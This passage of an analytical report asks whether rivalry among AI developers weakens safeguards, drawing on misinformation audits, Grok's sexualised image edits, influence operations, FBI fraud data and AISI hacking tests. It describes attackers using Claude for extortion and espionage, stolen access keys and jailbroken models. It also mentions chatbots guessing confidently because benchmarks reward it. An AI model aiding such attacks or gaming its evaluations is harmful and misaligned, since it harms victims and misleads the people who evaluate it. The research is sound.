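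Outside ratings at least use the same questions for every company. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, asks independent experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five others, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

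These companies sell similar products and compete with one another, yet their grades differ widely. So competition can't be the only thing that determines how careful a company is, and managers seem to have some choice. But competition could still have lowered every grade. The index also gives considerable weight to what companies publish, so a company with well-written policies and weak safeguards might get a higher grade than it deserves. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic's policy change and OpenAI's pause.

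### Separating rivalry from other causes

The cases differ in whether anyone named competition as a cause and in how easily something else could explain them.

| Case | Did the company name competition? | Other possible causes | Bearing on the first link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of work on GPT-4 (2023) | Yes, as a reason for more care | An unfamiliar technology, reputation | Counts against it |
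| OpenAI's rival clause (2025) | Yes, as a condition for changing safeguards | A wish for flexibility | Supports it directly, but only as a stated intention |
| Removal of persuasion (2025) | No | Strict criteria, cost of testing | Only fits it |
| Shorter testing (2025) | No, but press reports did | Automation, smaller changes between models | Supports it directly if the reports are right |
| Flattering update (2025) | No | Reliance on user ratings | Only fits it |
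| Anthropic's policy change (2026) | Yes | Politics, cost, unclear test results | Supports it directly, for promises about future models |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | No | Public scrutiny, an unreliable product | Counts against it |

The two written policies are the strongest direct evidence, but they describe what a company would do in the future. Neither shows that a weaker safeguard reached the public, so they don't establish the second link. The reports of shorter testing come closer, but they don't identify a specific danger that longer testing would have caught.

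Companies' stated reasons are also imperfect evidence. A company that wants to drop an expensive promise has an incentive to blame its rivals, because this sounds better than saving money, so Anthropic's explanation may exaggerate the role of competition. OpenAI's replies about testing may understate it, since a company that has rushed a product has an incentive to deny doing so.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six. The company said the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent assessments over thorough ones. This explanation is plausible, so the change may reflect what the company learned rather than competitive pressure. However, a company could also have solved the problem by hiring more people or releasing models less often, and competition makes both more expensive.

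Politics is even harder to separate from competition, because the two influence each other. Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate as a reason for its rewrite, and part of that climate comes from the fear of losing to China. All the American companies also went through the same political changes at about the same time, so we can't compare one with the others to isolate the effect of politics.

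The rival clause could eventually provide a better test of whether competition weakens safeguards, because it lets OpenAI adjust them in one area at a time. Suppose a competitor released a model with strong hacking abilities and weak safeguards, and OpenAI then relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards but not its biological ones. Competition would be the more likely explanation, since a change in politics or a general need to save money would probably have affected both. OpenAI would have to announce the change, so outsiders could check the timing.

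## What is measured about AI-made misinformation

The companies' written rules show what they might do under pressure, but not what reached the public. Outsiders can partly check the latter, because anyone can question a chatbot or prompt a video generator. They know much less about how many people see the false results, and least about how many believe them.

### Chatbots that stopped refusing

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, has audited chatbots repeatedly since 2024. In each round, its analysts pick ten false claims spreading online and ask the leading chatbots about each one in three ways. One prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is written as if by a user who wants help spreading it. The chatbot can repeat the claim, refute it or give no real answer.

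According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year they stopped declining to answer. The table also includes the two preceding months, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column excludes unanswered questions.

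| Month | Repeated the claim | No answer | Refuted it | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If chatbots in August 2024 had answered every question, with the same error rate as on the ones they did answer, they would have given false answers to 26% of questions instead of 18%. Answering more questions could therefore account for about half of the year's rise. The other half could be because answers got worse, or because the questions chatbots used to avoid were harder.

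Correct answers also became more common, rising from 51% to 65%. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, fell slightly from 33 to 30 points. If a false answer does twice as much harm and so counts double, the score fell from 15 to −5. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that its broader failure rate, which counts non-answers as failures, had improved from 49% to 35%.

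Competition could well have contributed to the fall in refusals, since a user who gets no answer from one chatbot can ask another. NewsGuard wrote in its description of the audits that developers no longer want to settle for an "incomplete product" that avoids questions about the news. NewsGuard sells testing to these companies, so it may know something about their motives, but it also has a reason to present accuracy as a selling point.

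Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that developers had both made their chatbots readier to answer and given them access to the web, and that these changes improved some answers but also spread some falsehoods. Even without competition, a company would have wanted its chatbot to know recent news.

The doubling is unreliable because it compares two single months. Between July and August 2025 the false rate rose by 15 points, almost as much as over the whole year. With only ten claims in a round, replacing one that no chatbot repeats with one that they all repeat would raise the rate by ten points. In June, for instance, six of 11 chatbots said that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Talbot and Olson point out that the *Telegraph* had also run the story, so its readers could have been misled without using a chatbot.

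NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an overall rate of just over 28% from January 2026, the latest on NewsGuard's public pages. For the same reason, this is not good evidence of an improvement on 35%.

Chatbots from different developers repeat false claims at very different rates. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Google's Gemini in 17% and Mistral's chatbot in 37% (Euronews, 2025). Mistral's rate was the same as a year before, while Perplexity's had risen from zero to 46%. Each chatbot probably gave about 30 answers, as in June, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is only two answers and could be due to chance. The change at Perplexity is too large to be due to chance, but NewsGuard offered no explanation for it.

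### Ordinary questions about the news

NewsGuard's rates are high partly because it asks only about claims it knows to be false. For their study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used questions audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers they had collected from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

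The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim next to it. A smaller share, 20% of answers, had a significant problem with accuracy. Copilot, for example, told Dutch journalists that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the others, but almost all of the difference came from its sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

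The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding and similarly concludes that accuracy suffers when chatbots try to answer everything. But the BBC's own results show that a chatbot can start answering more questions and get more of them right. Its journalists found significant accuracy problems in 31% of answers in December 2024 and in 25% six months later. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, while its share of inaccurate answers fell from 46% to 25%.

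This comparison rests on 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It may understate the improvement, because the BBC first tested paid versions of three of the four chatbots and later tested free ones. The broadcasters are also not neutral, since they want AI companies to credit their work and regulators to intervene. The EBU was still using the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, a tenth of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, and developers had replaced most of the models that the figure describes.

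A newer study suggests that chatbots have become much better at answering straightforward questions about the news. In February 2026, Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, 2026). The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average of 88.1% and notes that the best systems scored roughly 60% in 2022 and in the low 80s in 2024 on an earlier test of this type. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, and every model did worst in Hindi.

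Suzgun and Zou then added a small false detail to some of the questions. Grok 4 still got 70% of these right, but GPT-5 got only 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered 55% of the questions correctly, so noticing a false detail didn't guarantee a correct answer.

These results fit the theory that competition rewards accuracy where customers can check it. A user can look up a number from today's news, but a user whose question assumes something false doesn't know there is anything to look up. Still, better search tools would have produced much of the improvement since 2022 regardless of competition, and nobody has comparable data over time for questions that contain false details.

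Competition could also encourage confident mistakes. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that chatbots guess because the usual tests reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. If it answers "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 80. If it guesses, it scores about 85, and its developer can advertise the higher score against its rivals'. This effect of competition is plausible, but no one has shown that the companies under the most pressure train the models most prone to guessing.

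### Compared with a search engine

A false answer from a chatbot adds to misinformation only if the user would otherwise have found a more accurate one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is unusual in checking this. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots corrected the false premise.

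On average, the chatbots refuted the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge the stories more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their links did worse than the links. Google's summaries were usually right, while Microsoft Bing's were usually wrong.

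For these 15 stories, switching from search to a chatbot would have reduced a person's exposure to propaganda, while reading only the search summary would have increased it. The companies chose to put those summaries at the top of the page, and Google's users can't turn them off. Competition from chatbots is an obvious motive for that choice, though NPR didn't investigate it. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, even though Microsoft faces strong competition.

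Google objected, reasonably, that such questions are rare. If one question in 200 concerned a fresh piece of propaganda and the chatbot got a quarter of those wrong, it would repeat propaganda in one answer in 800. The one in 200 is a made-up figure, because no audit measures what people normally ask.

Fact-checkers still find many errors in chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British charity, reported in August that several models gave false information about fake images and online rumours, even after it had published fact checks on them. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that in September Reporters Without Borders found chatbots passing on material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. But when Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 civic questions every day for ten weeks, none repeated the central falsehoods.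 Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* lists the usual faults as outdated information and rules for one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere.

### Two video apps in one week

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI released rival apps for sharing AI-made videos. OpenAI opened its Sora app to the public on the 30th, within about a week of Meta announcing Vibes, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) noted. Meta's announcement can't have prompted OpenAI to build the app, because OpenAI's *Sora 2* announcement mentions that the whole company had been using it since the previous week, but it could have affected the launch date.

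OpenAI launched the app with protections. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every video carried a visible watermark and hidden data about its origin, and the company could trace videos back to Sora. Users who wanted to appear in videos first had to record themselves to prove who they were. Axios pointed out that copyright owners were less protected, because they had to ask for their material to be removed. This is roughly what one would expect of a company that protects its users better than outsiders, but the watermark protected outsiders too.

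Rubinson and Chomnalez (*OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025) tested Sora for NewsGuard by asking it for videos of 20 false claims, five of which came from Russian disinformation campaigns. Sora produced 16 of the videos. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The result shows that Sora's safeguards were weak, but the test didn't include Vibes or an older video generator, so it doesn't show whether competition made them weaker. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reported that other researchers made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, then told the *Guardian* that the safeguards were "not real".

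Watermarks help identify a video as AI-made only while they stay on it. NewsGuard showed chatbots 20 unwatermarked videos made with Sora, which comes from the same company as ChatGPT. Grok failed to recognise 95% as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

OpenAI tightened several rules after the launch. Within days it promised copyright owners more control, and in October it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. In March 2026 it published a new overview of its protections, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) summarised. On 26 April it withdrew Sora. People could still make fake videos with other companies' generators.

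### Grok's image editor

Elon Musk's company xAI was much less cautious. In late December 2025 it let people on the social network X use its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures posted there, and users began asking Grok to undress women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

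In January, X restricted image-making to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

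This is strong evidence that a product with weak safeguards reached the public, but most of the harm didn't come from misinformation. A fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

It also fits poorly with a race to the bottom, because xAI's rivals didn't loosen their restrictions. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. A company entering a crowded market may do this to stand out. The result can be one very permissive product among several strict ones, and users who want such images then know which one to use.

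### Influence operations

AI companies also publish reports on covert propaganda campaigns that used their products. In a May 2024 report, OpenAI described five campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. It rated them on a scale from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for one that leads to a policy response or violence, and none scored above 2. In April 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold political influence through more than 100 fake accounts. The business used Claude to decide when each account should like, share or comment on a post, and no post went viral.

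OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, a total that includes hackers and scammers. We can't use such totals to measure a trend, because they rise when a company hires more investigators and leave out anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

One case bears on whether a single company's caution makes a difference. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

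Better evidence on quantity comes from outside the companies. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers NPR consulted, and his colleagues studied a Russian-linked website that started using OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them about as persuasive as the older ones. This supports the third link on supply, but it doesn't show that the site gained readers who believed it.

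### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale in the November 2026 midterm elections. By one count, which Nieman Lab took from Poynter, they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large mostly because the 2024 figure was tiny, below about $62,000. The $187 million would be less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, had projected for the whole election cycle. About 90% of the AI ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

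Not all AI-made content is misleading. Some campaigns used AI instead of buying stock footage, and an invented family in an ad doesn't mislead anyone about anything important. At the other extreme, one ad showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue he never gave.

Many cases fall between honest and deceptive. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released AI-fabricated footage of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words he had really said to a print reporter. An ad filmed entirely with ordinary cameras can also be completely false. The $187 million therefore measures how widely campaigns adopted AI, not how much they deceived voters.

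Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them didn't disclose it. The true share may be higher, because AI videos without labels are easier to miss. An undisclosed fake speech is a much bigger problem than an undisclosed stock image, but both count equally toward the percentage.

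### Whether more supply means more misinformation

In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that three fears were overblown: that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each person.

- On quantity, they replied that most people see little of the falsehood already online because they get their news from familiar outlets, and a small minority who go looking for it see most of it. Twice as many false articles don't give that minority twice as much time.
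- On quality, they replied that propagandists rarely need it. An old photograph with a new caption often works well enough.
- On tailoring, they replied that a propagandist still needs data about people and a way to reach them, and that targeted messages have had modest effects.

If demand and distribution limit misinformation, and AI increases only the supply, then the third link is weak for misinformation, however careless the developers have been.

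The 2024 elections mostly fit this argument. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined, with no sign that they changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections and judged that half weren't meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

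There is less evidence from 2025. Days before Ireland's presidential election that October, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. She won with 63% of the vote. One case proves very little, and her lead was so large that even an effective fake might not have changed the result. For the 2026 midterms, the spending figures show that the supply of ads grew enormously, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how the ads affected votes or beliefs.

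All these counts miss fakes that nobody recognised. Meta's fact-checkers also choose what to check, and the 2024 studies came before Sora. The evidence therefore supports Simon and colleagues well for the tools of 2024, but less well for those of 2026. Simon and Altay put a similar caveat in the title of their later review of the evidence, *Don't Panic (Yet)*.

Chatbots provide the best objection to the argument that low demand for falsehoods protects people from them. That argument assumes people mostly ignore falsehoods they didn't ask for, but someone who asks a chatbot why Ukraine bombed a monastery wants the truth and could still get a false answer. His protection depends on the answer's accuracy, which is the developer's responsibility. NPR's evidence suggests, though, that he would have been somewhat worse off with a search engine.

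Distribution has also changed. Simon and colleagues could treat making a fake and spreading it as separate steps, because in 2023 a person who made one still had to find an audience. Sora and Vibes came with their own feeds, and Grok posted its images directly into conversations on X. When the developer also runs the feed, a single product launch can increase both the supply of fakes and their distribution.

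Others reply that fakes do harm by making people doubt what is real. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this "liar's dividend" on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a scandal as misinformation kept more support when people had read about it, but not when they had watched it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the video result may no longer hold.

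Laboratory studies have found that chatbots can change political opinions, but this is a weaker objection because Velez and colleagues found only a small effect in ordinary use.

### Looking for the race in the data

To link these results to competition between developers, we would need a measure of misinformation that changed when competition did. None of the series here was designed for that. NewsGuard's begins in 2024, when every leading chatbot already had strong rivals, so it has no period of weaker competition for comparison. Within it, Mistral's false rate stayed the same and Perplexity's rose sharply, although both companies were competing in the same market.

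The timing of the video apps fits the idea that competition increases misinformation, but there is no comparison to test it against, and Grok's rivals didn't follow its example. Campaigns' spending on AI ads shows that they wanted cheap video, and competition presumably helped make it cheap, whether or not any developer was careless.

Gemini's refusals are the closest thing to evidence of competition's effect. Google restricted what Gemini would say about elections in 2024, while rival chatbots answered many of the same questions. In the BBC's test that December, Gemini was almost the only chatbot still refusing questions about the news, and by the following summer it had stopped refusing. Competition would produce this pattern if it led the last cautious company to drop a safeguard that annoys its customers. Better search tools or the end of an election year would also produce it. Even if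 competition was the reason, it's hard to count the result as more misinformation, because Gemini's answers had become more accurate by then.

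## What is measured about AI-assisted cybercrime

Researchers can check a chatbot's answers about the news, but they can't watch criminals work, and a victim who receives a forged letter may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Evidence of AI's role in cybercrime comes from four kinds of source. AI developers see how people use their products, police forces collect reports from victims, and testers measure what models can do in simulated attacks. Experts and companies also issue warnings, which are mostly forecasts and sometimes draw on confidential evidence.

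### Cases that developers disclose

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. According to The Japan Times (2025), the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious institutions, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If all 17 received demands in that range, the demands totalled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, though the victims may have paid less. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described this case, as well as North Koreans who used AI to get remote jobs by fraud and a seller of AI-written ransomware, which locks victims' data until they pay.

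In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Alleged Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate major parts of an operation against about 30 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025). Anthropic said only a few of the attempts succeeded. This was spying rather than cybercrime, but an extortionist could use the same abilities.

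Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes larger cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026. The most serious criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and gained access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records from an airline. They also broke into a software company and obtained data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

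Some of the spying cases involved junior people, including two undergraduates in a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. In CyberScoop's summary, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

If that is right, it supports the third link, from models to more crime. Anthropic tries to estimate what it calls *uplift*, or how much more harm someone did with AI than they would have done without it. This is the right thing to measure, but the estimates depend on investigators' judgement. For instance, they think several of these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Nobody observed the same criminals attempting the same thefts without AI, and ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases.

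Anthropic also warns that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse". A broader sample is 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the total depends partly on how hard the company looked.

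Other developers have disclosed smaller or less dramatic cases. In February 2026, OpenAI described a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men and was apparently run from Cambodia. The same month, Google reported that state-backed hackers were using its Gemini models for research and for writing deceptive messages, but that it had not seen them gain any breakthrough ability. Google's report came before the large jump in capability two months later, so this may no longer be true.

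### What victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the most detailed official count. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, the FBI labelled some complaints "AI related". There were 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million.

| Kind of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
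|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Posing as a boss or supplier to get a payment | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | None | 0% |
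| All cybercrime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

The 4.3% is based on complaints labelled as containing a reference to AI, so it isn't an estimate of AI's share of cybercrime. It leaves out victims who never suspected that AI was used, and the FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. It can also include frauds committed without AI. For example, someone who put her savings into a bogus fund might mention in her complaint that the fund promised to trade shares with AI. And when a criminal did use AI, we can't tell from the label whether he would have got the money anyway.

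We also can't tell from the $893 million figure whether AI-related losses are rising, because the FBI didn't use the label in earlier years. Even if all $893 million were new, and none of it would have been lost without AI, it would explain only about a fifth of the roughly $4.3 billion rise in overall losses. The rest would have to come from AI that victims didn't notice or from something else.

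The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is partly because investment fraud, which causes large losses, makes up a fifth of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 for all complaints. Even this smaller gap might arise because people who lose more write longer complaints and so are more likely to mention AI.

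People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses, close to their 37% share of all losses.

Fraud with cloned voices accounts for little of the money in these figures, despite the attention it gets. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Fake videos of celebrities and executives probably cost victims far more, because criminals use them to promote fraudulent investments, but the FBI gives no separate total for these losses.

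A single large case can change such totals. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. In the equivalent FBI category, AI-related complaints about people posing as bosses or suppliers, reported losses were $30 million in 2025. A single loss the size of Arup's would have nearly doubled that figure, so the total depends heavily on whether a few companies choose to report.

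Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes similar crimes. It calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and says criminals use AI to tailor their stories to victims, impersonate bank staff and screen possible victims by voice. Its chapters on AI and online fraud give no comparable figure for how much of this crime involves AI.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is a better measure of fraud as a whole, because it is based on what a sample of residents say has happened to them and so includes fraud that nobody reported to the police. Its estimate for the year to March 2025 was about 4.2 million incidents, 31% more than the year before. The published figures sort these incidents by kind of fraud but don't show whether AI played a part. We would expect a rise of that size if AI were making fraud much easier, but also if criminals had found new ways to reach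 people or move money.

### What the tests measure

Tests of what models can do are much more precise than crime figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks and records which ones they complete. It reports the results as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

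AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, instead of less than threefold. In April, models from two rival companies, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend.

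Other groups found similar rates with different tasks. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks from data collected by the evaluation group METR.

The original test is now largely too easy for the newest models. It contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore built harder simulated networks. The hardest had stronger security than its predecessors, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke into this network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

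These tests show that models have quickly become much better at hacking. They are weaker evidence about crime, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, while a criminal using the public version has to deal with those safeguards. The earlier simulated networks also lacked the security staff who respond to alarms at real companies. The tests provide no evidence about whether developers have been careless.

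The trend is still relevant to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic reached almost the same level in the same month. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 68.6%. Two companies this close have good reason to hurry. But a government laboratory or a monopolist might also have made fast progress, and we have no such case for comparison.

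Official warnings now rely heavily on results like these. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells all organisations that the progress of frontier models has changed the risks they face. A public agency has less reason to exaggerate than a company that sells security tools, but this warning describes what attackers could do and doesn't measure how many attacks they have carried out.

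### How soon looser models catch up

If a leading company keeps strong safeguards on its best model, criminals can wait until an open-weight model is equally good. AISI estimates this wait by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as each new open-weight one, then counting the months between their release dates. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short hacking tasks and matched Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks.

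AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best open-weight model can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the best closed model can.

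The gap depends on the test. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack.

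Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that it performs about as well on three newer simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, and concludes that the gap has "broadly held". The models anyone can download have improved a great deal in the meantime.

The gap may be smaller for criminals than it was in these tests, which ran the closed models with their safeguards off. For a criminal who can't get past the safeguards of a leading product, an open-weight model may already be the most capable tool available. It may also be cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

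Rivalry plausibly contributes to this route in two ways. A company that is behind can publish a model to win users, and it can catch up faster by *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale without permission. A leader that releases a model early also brings forward the date when criminals can download something similar, if followers depend heavily on distillation. The effect is much smaller if followers would have made the same progress without it.

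### Which tools criminals choose

If misusers seek the weakest safeguards, criminals should gather on the least restricted tool that is good enough for their purposes. Anthropic's cases can't show whether this happens, because Anthropic can only see the use of Claude. Everyone in those cases used Claude, which has relatively strong safeguards, but that would be true even if nine in ten criminals used something else.

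Thefts of access to AI models are better evidence. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A thief can sell a key or use it at the customer's expense, and the activity appears to come from the customer. The French-speaking activist ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased version of Claude. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly supplied a different model.

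People probably wouldn't take this much trouble if a free open-weight model served them equally well, so at least some hackers seem to want the most capable model, even with its safeguards. This makes a leading company's precautions more useful than the weakest-safeguard theory implies, though customer identity checks don't help much when a criminal uses a real customer's key.

By contrast, Europol reports that criminals frequently rely on public models whose restrictions they have bypassed, and that models altered to remove those restrictions are available on the dark web. It doesn't estimate how many criminals use each kind.

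The choice probably depends on the crime. Breaking into a well-defended company is difficult, so a better model helps a hacker, and a delay of four to seven months could matter to his victims. Fraudulent letters, such as one to a pensioner in the name of her bank, are easy enough that models could write them well in 2023. People have been able to download such models for years, so a thief would gain very little if a leading company became less strict about these letters. Competition between today's leading developers is therefore a more plausible cause of extra hacking than of extra written fraud. Cloned voices and faces are somewhere in between, because their quality has been improving more recently.

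The cases Anthropic has published provide slight evidence that precautions work. Apart from one instance of distillation, none involved misuse of its newest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. But criminals also had fewer chances to misuse these models, because they were newer than the others and Anthropic had kept at least one of them from general release.

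### What defenders gain

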